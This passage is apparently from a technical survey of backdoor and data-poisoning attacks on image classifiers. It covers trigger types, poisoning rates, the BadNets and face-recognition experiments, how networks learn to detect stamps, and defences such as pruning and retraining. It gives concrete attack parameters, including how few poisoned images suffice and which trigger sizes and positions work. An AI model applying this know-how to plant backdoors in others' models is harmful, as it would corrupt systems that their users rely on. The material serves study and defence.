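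A warp breaks the assumption that each pixel depends only on the pixel in the same place. If a warp samples half a pixel to the right, the first three values in the top row of the 4 × 4 example (10, 20, 30, 40) become 15, 25 and 35, each the average of two neighbours. If the second pixel were 60, the first would become 35, even though its original value was still 10. No arrays a and b can reproduce this dependence on a neighbouring pixel. The warp has no effect in an area of uniform colour.

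People find such warps hard to see. Forty people who had first learned how each attack worked judged whether images of traffic signs were genuine. They were wrong 28% of the time with warped signs, but at most 7.7% of the time with earlier triggers such as patches and blends.

With ordinary poisoning, the attack succeeded, but the network had learned small pixel-level artefacts left by the warping, and not necessarily the warp itself. A search for a mask and pattern found a few scattered pixels that activated the backdoor. So a trigger outside the pixelwise family can still produce a backdoor that a small pixel pattern activates. Nguyen and Tran then added training images with randomly altered warps and correct labels, so that the artefacts no longer reliably indicated the target label.

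### Photographic filters

The TrojAI challenge, a competition in detecting backdoored models, used Instagram filters as some of its triggers. The Kelvin filter reduces an image to earth tones of green, brown and orange, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The Gotham filter turns an image black and white, according to *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

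*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) says that filters are harder to handle than small coloured polygons because a filter affects the whole image and its effect depends on the image underneath. Both reasons are true, but neither makes a filter non-pixelwise. A blend over the whole image is pixelwise and has both properties, and even the change made by an opaque polygon depends on what it covers.

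A black-and-white filter is outside the family because it mixes colour channels. Suppose it replaces red, green and blue with their average. A pixel of (200, 100, 0) becomes (100, 100, 100), but (200, 200, 200) stays the same. The same red value of 200 gives two different results, so no fixed a and b can describe the filter's effect on the red channel.

Other changes treat each channel separately but are nonlinear. For example, rounding every value to the nearest multiple of 50 turns 105 and 115 into 100, and 130 into 150. *UNICORN* (2023) lists this kind of rounding, called quantisation, as a trigger in "numerical space" and warps as triggers in "feature space". It reserves "pixel space" for the mask-and-pattern formula, which earlier methods of recovering triggers depend on.

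These names don't have fixed meanings. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a feature space attack as one where the difference between T(x) and x is not constant. That definition also includes stamps and blends, and excludes little except the additive trigger.

Cheng and colleagues' own trigger is a generative network that redraws a photograph as if it had been taken at sunset. As with the warp, plain poisoning made the classifier respond to a simpler feature, in this case a purplish tint, so a simple colour filter could activate the backdoor without the sunset effect. They countered this by repeatedly generating images with the simple feature, labelling them correctly and retraining the classifier.

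### Stickers in front of a camera

An attacker who uses a real sticker changes the scene before the camera takes the picture. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) models the sticker as an object at pixel location l and scale s. These account for position and distance, but tilting the sticker also changes its shape in the image, which alters the mask. Dim light darkens the pattern, so white may be recorded as grey, and blur at the edges mixes the sticker with the background, as a fractional mask would. The attacker therefore doesn't fully control the mask m or the pattern p.

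Small changes to an ordinary stamp at test time can make the attack much less effective. Li, Zhai and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 stamp of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. When they moved the stamp by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, while brightening them had little effect. Chen and colleagues' blended triggers behaved similarly, working when they were stronger than in training but not when they were weaker.

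A defender can exploit the same weakness by shrinking each test image by four pixels and randomly padding it back to size. In one network, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1.6% and lowered clean accuracy by about four points. An attacker who expects this defense can apply random flips and shrinking to the poisoned training images, which returned the success rate to 100%. Li, Zhai and colleagues also printed a few stamped images and photographed them from near and far. The network trained with random transformations gave all of them the target label, while the ordinary attack failed.

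On faces, the trigger object's position matters more than its presence. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that networks respond more strongly to features near the centre of the face than to those at its edge. Chen and colleagues photographed five people from five angles, each wearing real glasses, and found that the attacker had to add real photographs to the training set alongside the edited ones. Even then, results varied from person to person.

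Less visible triggers are often more fragile under physical changes, a trade-off that Abbasi and colleagues describe for blending. Visible patches can also be fragile. In the sticker tests of *BadCLIP++* (2026), the BadNets patch lost most of its effect when the camera angle changed or the target was off-centre, while a pattern resembling a QR code lost much less. *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the interaction between objects in the scene as the trigger instead of a visual pattern. Against two object detectors, it succeeded almost every time in ordinary video, and its success rate fell by only 5% at extreme angles and longer distances.

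## Stamped images with false labels

The most direct way to teach a network a trigger is the relabelled attack, also called dirty-label or corrupted-label poisoning. The attacker takes training images from other classes, stamps the trigger on each one and gives it the target label t. If t is "bird", stamped images of frogs and trucks are all labelled "bird".

### The poisoned set and its loss

Let D be the set of clean examples and S the images the attacker picks from classes other than t. The poisoned training set is

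D′ = D ∪ {(T(x), t) : x in S}

The method has hardly changed since 2017. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) stamps and relabels a fraction ρ of the training images, then trains as usual. Each backdoored model is paired with a clean model that has the same architecture, settings and random seed, so any difference between the two must come from the poisoned data.

Dividing the loss of Guo and colleagues, a clean sum plus a poisoned sum, by the total number of examples shows how the poisoning rate ρ weights the two parts:

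L(θ) = (1 − ρ) × (average loss on clean images) + ρ × (average loss on stamped images)

Suppose 50 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are stamped, so ρ is 0.1%. A network unaffected by the stamp might give the target label a probability of 1% on those images, so each has a loss of about 4.6. Together, the stamped images add 0.001 × 4.6 = 0.0046 to L. If the network learns to give the target label a probability of 90%, their contribution falls to 0.0001.

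A rule that applies only to stamped images reduces the total loss by only a tiny amount, but it doesn't change the first part of the loss, because clean images don't carry the stamp. Learning that frogs are birds would be a much worse way to fit the false labels, because it would also misclassify clean frogs. With fifty stamped images spread over nine classes, each class has five or six stamped images and nearly 5,000 clean images with the true label.

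### Adding copies or replacing originals

Gu and colleagues added stamped copies and kept the originals, so their network was trained on two versions of each copied digit, a plain one with its true label and a stamped one with a false label. The stamp was the only difference between the images. Khan and Abusaqer stamped the selected images in place, which removed the clean originals from D.

The poisoned fraction of the training set, ρ, depends on whether stamped copies are added or images are stamped in place. Adding stamped copies of 10% of the images gives ρ = 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 9.1%, while stamping 10% in place gives ρ = 10%. Adding a stamped copy of every image raises ρ to only 50%.

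Relabeling the stamped images also changes the class sizes. If an attacker stamps 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images in place, taking them all from the nine other classes, the target class grows from 5,000 to 10,000 images, half of them stamped. Each of the other classes shrinks to about 4,444.

In-place poisoning can take a large share of a small class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) attacked a classifier of spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, by relabelling patched truck recordings as cars. A poisoning rate of just 0.5% used up about 26% of the truck recordings, because there were only about 182 of them. The network then classified 94.87% of trucks as cars, with or without the patch. The paper attributes this to the shortage of clean trucks, but that may not be the whole explanation, since about three quarters of the trucks kept their correct label.

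### Which classes get which label

There are three common ways to assign the false labels:

- All-to-one: stamped images from every other class get the label t.
- One-to-one: only stamped images from one source class get the label t.
- All-to-all: a stamped image from class i gets the label i + 1, and the last class wraps round to the first.

*BadPatches* (2025) calls an attack source-specific if the poisoned images come from one chosen class, and source-agnostic if they may come from any class.

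Stamping images from only one class doesn't reliably confine the backdoor to that class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested a one-to-one attack on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 patch and a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The patch succeeded on 92% of images from the source class, but also on 54% of images from the eight classes that were neither the source nor the target. The training set had no stamped images from those eight classes with correct labels, which could have taught the network to ignore the patch on them.

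The attacker can reduce this spillover by also stamping an equal number of images from the eight classes and keeping their correct labels. Doing so lowered the spillover to 25%, while the success rate on the source class stayed at 92%. With a single altered pixel as the trigger, the spillover fell from 36% to 4%.

In an all-to-all attack, the network has to detect the stamp and still recognise the digit, for example to classify a stamped 7 as an 8. An all-to-one attack only requires it to detect the stamp, because the stamp alone determines the answer.

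### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues tested one-pixel and multi-pixel stamps on handwritten digits, using a network with two convolutional and two dense layers. Before poisoning, the network classified 99.5% of clean digits correctly. They ran the one-to-one attack, which they call a "single target attack", for all 90 ordered pairs of different digits.

With the single pixel, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some runs it fell by 0.05. The highest error on stamped digits was 0.09%, for 1s that the attacker wanted classified as 5s.

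In the all-to-all attack, the poisoned network had an average error of 0.56% on stamped digits, where any answer except the next digit counted as an error. Its error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the unpoisoned network. The poisoned network therefore recognised stamped digits almost as well as clean ones.

These results don't show that poisoned data alone would always have been enough. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or the batch size before training converged, which an attacker who only supplies data can't do. They also used a lot of poisoned data, reporting that the attack works when stamped images make up "only 10%" of the training set. Larger shares lowered the error on stamped digits and raised it on clean ones, as expected from the weights in the loss.

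The street-sign experiment used Faster R-CNN to find signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. When the trigger was a yellow square, the network classified 90.3% of stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. The rate was 94.2% for the bomb and 93.7% for the flower.

Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% before poisoning, and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% after it. But with the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class separately could have noticed this drop.

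Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how often. (They removed the note afterwards.)

The effect was weaker after retraining. In this scenario, a user downloads the backdoored US network, keeps its convolutional layers, and retrains the dense layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs in five categories. The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of stamped ones. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on stamped ones. Part of the backdoor therefore survived, but it caused scattered errors and gave the attacker no control over the network's output.

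The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version of the attack. Gu and colleagues found the neurons that respond to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20, which lowered accuracy to 45.1% on stamped signs and 68.3% on clean ones. This step goes beyond data poisoning because the attacker needs access to the weights.

Attacks have been less successful in more recent tests on traffic signs. *BadDet+* (2026) put triggers at random positions and tested several modern object detectors. Data poisoning alone could change an object's label in only two of the architectures, and only at poisoning rates above 50%. Making an object disappear also required control over the training. Gu and colleagues had an easier task, with three classes and a trigger that was always at the bottom of the sign.

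### Five, fifty or a hundred faces

Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor its training data and can only add a few labelled images to that data. They used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people and trained a network to name the person in each frame. An attack counted as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 85%.

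Their attack that needs the fewest poisoned images uses no stamp. The attacker picks one photograph, makes five copies with slight random noise, and labels them with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained network gave that name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. Five images are enough because the backdoor only has to work for one photograph.

A pattern has to work on any face. The number of images needed depends heavily on the pattern. In this table, α is the blend ratio.

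| Trigger | α in training | α in the test | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One photograph with noise | – | – | 5 | 100% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium | 1 | 1 | 57 | about 90% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium | 0.2 | 1 | 57 | over 90% |
| Black-framed glasses, large | 0.2 | 1 | 57 | 7% |
| Black-framed glasses, medium | 0.2 | 1 | 115 | 22% |
| Hello Kitty, whole image | 0.02 | 0.2 | 115 | 83% |
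| Hello Kitty, whole image | 0.02 | 0.2 | 577 | 99.9% |
| Random noise, whole image | 0.2 | 0.5 | 115 | 97% |

The figure of "around 50" images in the paper's abstract applies to a conspicuous pair of sunglasses. With 577 images, all the blended glasses tested succeeded more than 90% of the time. Glasses that the attacker had not used in training never activated the backdoor.

The number of poisoned images needed also depends on how much of the network learns from them. Chen and colleagues repeated some attacks on a network pre-trained on clean faces, retraining only its last layer. The attack using random noise now needed 11 images for a success rate of 99.9%. The attack using the Hello Kitty cartoon, blended at 0.05, needed 1,154 images to reach 93%, whereas 230 had been enough for 96% on the network trained from scratch.

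### How few stamped images are enough

Gu and colleagues had little reason to limit the number of poisoned images, since their attacker ran the training. Turner and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 to find out how many poisoned images it needs. They used a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network with connections that skip some layers. About 75 stamped and relabelled images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough for a very effective attack.

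Whether this attack used a larger share of poisoned data than the one with 57 sunglasses faces depends on whether the share is measured over the whole training set or the target class. The faces made up about 0.01% of their whole training set, a share 16 times smaller than that of the 75 stamped images. But the average person in the face data had about 470 images, so 57 more would make up about 11% of that person's class, while the 75 stamped images make up only 1.5% of a CIFAR-10 class.

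Chen and colleagues also drew 90 images per person in each pass through the data, regardless of how many images that person had. If the draws were random, the 57 stamped images would supply about 10 of those 90 for a target person with 470 clean images, and about 33 for one with 100. The attacker's choice of target could therefore make the same stamped images appear about three times as often in training.

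In *BackdoorBench*, a standard set of backdoor tests, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that success varied a lot when they repeated attacks with different randomly chosen images. The method of choosing the images made a difference at a poisoning rate of 1%, but hardly any at 10%.

The training set-up can matter even more once a defender responds. *TARE* (2026) tried to remove patch backdoors by fine-tuning (training the finished network a little further on clean images). After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 37% in the paper's own set-up but 1.5% in BackdoorBench's, which uses a different ResNet variant and twice the poisoning rate.

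Comparisons within one study avoid some of these problems. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which each all-to-one attack still succeeds about 90% of the time, averaging the results over ten networks. The image counts below are calculated from its rates and the dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
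| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 patch | 0.1% | 50 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | one pixel, changed by 75 levels | 0.5% | 250 | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 patch, blended at α = 0.2 | 5% | 2,500 | 96.9% |
| German traffic signs | 3 × 3 patch | 0.1% | 39 | 97.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 40 classes | 5 × 5 patch | 1% | 200 | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 91.59% with the opaque patch and 91.61% without poisoned images. The patch worked 99.9% of the time, so fewer than 50 poisoned images might have been enough. Making the patch faint raised the number of poisoned images to 2,500.

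Research on defences usually assumes far more poisoned data than the 0.1% that the patch needed on CIFAR-10. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that most tested only attacks that relabel the poisoned images, usually with visible patches. The most common poisoning rates were 1% and 5%. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) still uses a white 3 × 3 square at a poisoning rate of 10%, and *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) calls 1% "extremely low".

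High poisoning rates can make defences look more effective than they are. The detection method UNICORN originally identified 95% of patch backdoors planted at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 54% of those planted at 0.1%.

Wu and colleagues found that most defences easily removed the patch backdoor at a poisoning rate of 5%, in tests on images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. When Abad and colleagues tested defences on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one reduced the attacks' average success rate to 1% or less without ruining clean accuracy. Defences therefore remove the relabelled patch easily when images are small and the poisoning rate is high, but much less easily under other conditions.

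### Labels that anyone can see are wrong

A person can see without detection software that a frog with a checkerboard in the corner has been falsely labeled "bird", but such images are hard to find in a large training set. If 50 out of 50,000 images have false labels, someone who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of them. Checking 1,000 raises the chance to about 63%.

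Checks that don't compare an image with its label can miss every poisoned image. Chen and colleagues removed the 5% of training images that differed most from the average image, but this caught none of the poisoned images in the two attacks they tested. Counting the images per person didn't help either, because that number already varied widely in the clean data. A classifier trained on a small trusted set can do better by flagging images whose labels look unlikely, which leaves far fewer to inspect by hand.

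Guo and colleagues think an attacker who only supplies data will probably fail with false labels if the trainer inspects the images, unless the false labels are too few to be noticed.

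## How a convolutional network learns to detect the stamp

When stamped images carry false labels, the stamp is the only feature in them that predicts the label. A simple model of the network's score shows how strongly training then pushes the network to detect the stamp.

### A score with one extra term

Let z be the score for the target label, and split it into two parts:

z = s(x) + w·t

The first part, s(x), comes from the image's content. In the second part, t is 1 if the stamp is present and 0 if it isn't, and w is a weight that starts at 0. The probability of the target label is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so it is 50% when the score z is 0.

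Take a stamped frog with the false label "bird". A network that recognises frogs might give it s(x) = −5, a probability of 0.7%. The loss for the label "bird" is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), here about 5.0, and its slope with respect to w is

∂L/∂w = −t / (1 + eᶻ)

With t = 1 and z = −5, the slope has size 0.993, close to its maximum of 1. Training moves w against the slope, so w grows. At w = 5, the stamp's contribution to z exactly cancels the content's. At w = 10, z is 5 and the network assigns the stamped frog a 99.3% probability of being a bird. The size of the slope has shrunk to 0.007, so w almost stops growing.

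Clean images don't oppose this, because they have t = 0 and therefore a slope of 0, whatever their label. They do oppose changing s(x) to fit the false labels, because the network would then misclassify the far more numerous clean frogs. (If the stamped image really were a bird, s(x) would already be high and the slope on w small, which is why correct labels weaken the attack.)

In this model, a stronger signal can also make up for fewer poisoned images. If the detector returns t = 2 instead of 1, the slope on w doubles, and so does the effect of w on the score. Doubling t therefore makes the scores of stamped images rise four times as fast early in training, the same effect as using four times as many stamped images.

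Stamped images from many classes have little in common except the stamp, so a network should learn w better from them than from images of one class. Truong and colleagues tested this with a fixed number of poisoned flower photographs and a black square as the trigger. When the photographs came from one class, the attack succeeded on 54% of images with the ResNet-50 network and 37% with the NasNet network. When they came from all the other classes, it succeeded on 72% and 71%.

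### Computing t with a filter

No input to the network is called t, so the network has to compute it from pixels. For the 2 × 2 checkerboard in the earlier example, one filter is enough:

```
filter       stamped image            filter responses

+1  −1        10   20   30   40          0     0     0
−1  +1        50   60   70   80          0   145  −265
              90  100  255    0          0  −295   510
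             130  140    0  255
```

On the original image, all nine responses are 0. In the corner, for example, 110 − 120 − 150 + 160 = 0. On the stamped image, the window that lines up with the stamp gives 510, and no other window gives more than 145. Adding a bias of −500 and then replacing negative numbers with 0 leaves 10 at the stamp and 0 everywhere else. Max pooling keeps the largest of the nine values, 10, and a weight of 0.1 turns this into t = 1.

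Engineers call this a matched filter because its weights follow the pattern it detects. An exact copy of the pattern isn't always the best choice, because the filter should rely less on pixels that vary a lot in ordinary images.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) derive the best weights for a single artificial neuron that can square the output of its filter. Their trigger adds a fixed array v to normally distributed data. The filter that responds most strongly to v, relative to the data's ordinary variation, is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data within a class. If pixels vary independently, each weight is proportional to the trigger's change to that pixel divided by the pixel's variance. For example, if the trigger changes two pixels equally and their standard deviations are normally 10 and 50, the first pixel's weight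 is 25 times the second's. By this rule, a bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in images of handwritten digits is close to an ideal trigger.

Seddik and Seddik fixed the filter in this direction for their main analysis. When they instead trained every parameter with gradient descent, the learned filter's overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum possible.

An attacker can use a weaker trigger when the network learns its filter. In their model, an attacker who cuts the number of poisoned images by a factor of 100 needs a trigger 10 times stronger if the network's features are frozen, which agrees with the t = 2 calculation above. If the filter adapts to the trigger, the trigger only has to be about 3.2 times stronger. They also trained full networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. At every poisoning rate, a weaker trigger was enough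 for the networks that learned their features than for those with frozen features.

### From one position to all of them

The filter in the example detects the checkerboard anywhere in the image, because the same weights slide over the whole image and the pooling keeps the largest response from any position. But many networks pool only over small blocks. Gu and colleagues' digit network pools twice over 2 × 2 blocks, which leaves a 4 × 4 grid for each of the 32 filters in its last convolutional layer. A dense layer then gives each of these 512 numbers its own weights.

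If the stamp is always in the bottom-right corner during training, a stamp detector outputs 0 at every other grid position, so the weights applied to its output there receive no gradient. A stamp in the top-left corner at test time would activate the same filter, but training would not have adjusted the weights at that position to use the filter's output.

The attacker can avoid this by varying the stamp's position during training. Repeating the stamp in all four corners serves a similar purpose when the training software flips images. But random placement spreads the same number of poisoned images over many positions. Truong and colleagues compared a black square in a fixed place with the same square at random places. In both cases, they replaced 10% of the target class with poisoned images. The table gives the average attack success rate over all target classes.

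| Network | Images | Fixed square | Randomly placed square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | flowers | 75% | 64% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 61% |
| NasNet | flowers | 65% | 58% |
| NasNet | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 53% |
| NasNet-Mobile | flowers | 33% | 15% |
| NasNet-Mobile | CIFAR-10 | 67% | 43% |

Some networks replace the dense layers with global average pooling, which averages each filter's responses over the whole grid. All positions then share one weight, so a stamp learned in one place should work anywhere.

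Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, found that a trigger learned in one position mostly fails in others. For each of three positions, they put an 8 × 8 random pattern there on 100 CIFAR-10 training images, then tested the pattern in all three. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time only when the training and test positions matched. Global average pooling raised the success rate in three of the mismatched cases, but only to about 33%. In a large sound-recognition network, however, it made the trigger work in every position.

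Earlier experiments in a master's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Koffas, 2021), gave more mixed results. Koffas trained networks with a square in a corner and tested them with the square in the middle. In one network, global average pooling raised the attack's success rate from under 1% to between 46% and 48%. In a ResNet-18, the rate rose from 3% to 25% for one corner and from 9% to 37% for the other. The attack still failed for most other mismatched positions.

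The filters have probably already encoded the stamp's position before the network averages their outputs. Koffas's first image network has six layers of 3 × 3 filters and three rounds of pooling, so each number in its final 4 × 4 grid can depend on a window 36 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole image. A late filter can therefore respond to a pattern only when it is near the bottom-right edge, and averaging the filter's output doesn't remove that dependence on position.

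### Filters and neurons that respond to the stamp

Gu and colleagues looked for a stamp detector inside their digit networks by plotting the 16 filters of the first layer, each 5 × 5 pixels. In both the network with the single-pixel stamp and the one with the larger pattern, some filters appeared to recognise only the trigger, judging by how their weights looked.

Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the street-sign network. They suggest that this network builds its detector over several layers, just as it combines edges and patches of colour into larger shapes, because the signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles. The last convolutional layer did contain three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not change the activity of the other neurons. The same groups responded to stamped Swedish signs after a user had retrained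 the dense layers.

Gu and colleagues multiplied these neurons' input weights by 100, five times the factor in the strengthened attack described earlier. This strengthened the backdoor, reducing accuracy on stamped Swedish signs from 61.6% to 30.8%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so the neurons must have been somewhat active on clean images. In a real network, t is small without the stamp, but not exactly 0.

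Wang and colleagues examined the second-to-last layer of networks for digits, traffic signs and faces. They ranked its neurons by how much the stamp changed their activity. The backdoor still worked when they kept only the top 1% and set the others to zero. In the four networks they had poisoned themselves, the top neurons were between 4 and 8.5 times as active on stamped images as on clean ones.

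Disabling the backdoor required switching off many more neurons than were needed to activate it. In the traffic-sign network, Wang and colleagues had to switch off about 30% of the layer's neurons before the attack success rate dropped to nearly 0, because lower-ranked neurons also carried the signal. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better. They had to remove at most 8% of its neurons in any of the four networks, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8 percentage points.

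The score model describes what happens next, in the last layer. That layer computes the target score as a weighted sum of the features φ(x) from the layer before, with weights v and a bias b. If the stamp changes the features by d(x), the score becomes

z = [v·φ(x) + b] + v·d(x)

The bracketed term is s(x), and v·d(x) is the stamp's contribution, w·t. This split is exact for a single image, and the only approximation is using the same w for all images.

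Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured the average of d(x) in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks. When they passed this average direction through the last layer, it added a lot to the target label's score and little to the other labels' scores. Other patterns that shifted the features the same way also activated the backdoor, so the detector isn't specific to the attacker's stamp.

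### Size and transparency

A larger stamp gives filters more pixels to respond to, which should increase t. Koffas tested this with just ten poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a square in the middle of the picture. After 30 passes through the training data, the success rates were:

| Square | Share of image | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 26.5% |
| 11 × 11 | 11.8% | 60.3% |
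| 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 81.0% |
| 17 × 17 | 28.2% | 89.9% |

These are very large stamps. With 50 or more poisoned images the size hardly mattered, because all of them worked well.

Shape had an effect too. A bar of 2 × 32 pixels across the middle did better on average than an 8 × 8 square there, at 76% against 61%, although both cover 64 pixels. Koffas's explanation is that the bar touches more filter positions. A 3 × 3 filter overlaps the square at 100 positions and the bar at 128. (Koffas counts 136 for the bar, but that includes two columns outside the image.)

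*A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (Abad et al., 2023) is the largest controlled study of stamps. Abad and colleagues report training 11,120 backdoored networks, varying the stamp's size, position and colour, the poisoning rate, the dataset and the architecture. They started from networks already trained on ImageNet and froze most of the weights, so the filters had little chance to adapt to the stamp.

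Their squares had sides 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's, so they covered only 0.16% to 0.64% of its area. In one setting, with a black square in the bottom-right corner and a poisoning rate of 1%, enlarging the side from 6% to 8% raised the attack's success rate against a ResNet from 40% to over 90%. Overall, size mattered more than the poisoning rate, which hardly mattered with the largest squares. This fits the t = 2 calculation only loosely, since t need not grow in proportion to size.

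A large stamp can also hide the object, which makes a clean network more likely to give a wrong answer. *BadBone* (2026), a study of backdoors in pre-trained networks, therefore measures a separate baseline for each trigger size. The baseline success rate was 13.5% for a trigger of size 5 and 17.0% for one of size 10. With larger triggers, the backdoored network reached a success rate of 98%.

Transparency weakens the filter's response. The example's checkerboard blended at α = 0.2 gives a response of 139 − 96 − 120 + 179 = 102, compared with 510 for the opaque version. A detector with a threshold of 500 would miss it. Training on the faint version would have to produce a lower threshold, which the opaque version would also exceed. This would explain why an attacker can train with a faint pattern and attack with a strong one, but not the reverse.

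Truong and colleagues varied α in 432 training runs with two whole-image patterns. Higher values raised the success rate considerably, and the best results came from patterns that people could plainly see. One run at α = 1 scored 0%. At that setting the pattern replaces the whole image, so all triggered images are identical and only 0% or 100% is possible. *A4O* (2025) weakened several kinds of trigger at test time only, and the success rate fell as the trigger got weaker.

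### Colour and place

Whether a stamp's colour works depends on what it covers. In the 2023 experiments, black squares in the dark corners of handwritten digit images mostly failed, while white squares there worked. With GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, a small white square succeeded almost 90% of the time and a black one about 10%. Those two squares were in different corners, but a comparison within one corner also favoured white.

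Colour mattered much less in *BadDet+*, where the attackers also control the training of the object detectors. Green, red, yellow and multi-coloured squares performed much like the original blue one, which often had the lowest success rate.

The best position changed with the dataset. On digits and CIFAR-10, Abad and colleagues found little difference between corners, but smaller squares did worse in the middle, where they overlap the object. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, only the middle worked reliably, and most corner stamps had success rates near 0%. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because objects in Tiny ImageNet are often off-centre. Koffas found that the size of the stamp could also change which position worked best. In one network, an 8 × 8 square did slightly worse in the middle than in the corners, while a 17 × 17 square did better in the middle, at 95%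 against 87% in the corners. In *BadBone*, stamps in the centre and the corner were almost equally effective, raising the error rate by 42.0 and 41.5 percentage points over the baseline.

### Architecture, regularisation and retraining

Among the four architectures in the 2023 study, VGG was usually the easiest to backdoor and AlexNet the hardest. Abad and colleagues attribute VGG's weakness to its large capacity, which lets it learn a pattern from very few images. Heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction showed that VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet switched to using the stamp when it was present, while AlexNet continued to use the whole image.

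With everything frozen except its last layer, AlexNet had an attack success rate of nearly 0%, and the backdoor worked only after Abad and colleagues retrained all its dense layers. The other three networks had batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each filter's output, and these stayed trainable and could have amplified a weak response to the stamp. AlexNet's resistance may therefore come partly from the set-up. Abad and colleagues suspect that the position of its dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, also plays a part, but they aren't sure.

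Regularisation adds a term to the loss to discourage some kinds of solution. Truong and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on poisoned flower photographs for each of several methods. Without regularisation, the black square succeeded 82% of the time. Soft nearest neighbours loss, which acts on the distances between images in the last hidden layer, reduced this to 51% and lowered clean accuracy only marginally. Penalising large scores, which in the score model limits w directly, helped less.

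Retraining on clean images is a harder test for the model. If t were exactly 0 on clean images, they would put no pressure on w and the backdoor should survive. It did in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where all four poisoned networks still had attack success rates above 93% after one pass through clean data, usually a tenth of the original training set. But when Truong and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 networks on clean images for a few passes, the square's success rate fell from 75% to 8% on flowers and from 74% to 4% on CIFAR-10.

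Wang and colleagues poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data, compared with about 1% to 2% for Truong and colleagues, and Wang's backdoors were stronger to begin with. Retraining can also weaken a backdoor without acting directly on w, because the filters that compute t share layers with those that recognise flowers, and an update for the flowers can damage the detector.

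## When theory says a fixed trigger can be learned

The score model in the last section assumed that the network can compute a signal that is zero on clean images. Theorists have studied when such a signal exists, how strong the trigger must be, and whether training finds it. A linear classifier is the easiest case.

### A direction that clean images never use

Let a linear classifier give the image x the score w·x, the sum of the pixel values times their weights, and answer "bird" when the score is positive. Suppose there is a direction u, an array of length 1, along which clean images have no component, so that u·x = 0 for all of them. Suppose also that the classifier ignores u, so w·u = 0. Now add c times u to the weights. The score of a clean image becomes

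(w + cu)·x = w·x + c(u·x) = w·x

No clean prediction changes, however large c is. But if an image with a score of −5 receives the trigger 0.1u, its new score is

(w + cu)·(x + 0.1u) = −5 + 0.1c

This is positive once c exceeds 50.

Handwritten digits have such a direction, because the corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used is dark in every clean image. If u is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and brightness runs from 0 to 1, the trigger 0.1u is a very dark grey dot. A white dot adds u and requires only c > 5. Stamping the white dot is the same as adding u, because the pixel goes from 0 to 1 either way.

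So a backdoored classifier exists, and testing it on clean digits would not expose the backdoor, no matter how many were used. But training on clean digits alone doesn't move c away from zero, so the attacker still needs poisoned examples.

### Training on one poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, prove that a single example can be enough for linear models. Their learner minimises its errors plus a penalty on large weights. Take a poisoned example su, which is the trigger alone at strength s with no picture underneath, and give it the desired output 1. If errors and penalty count equally, the part of the loss that depends on c is

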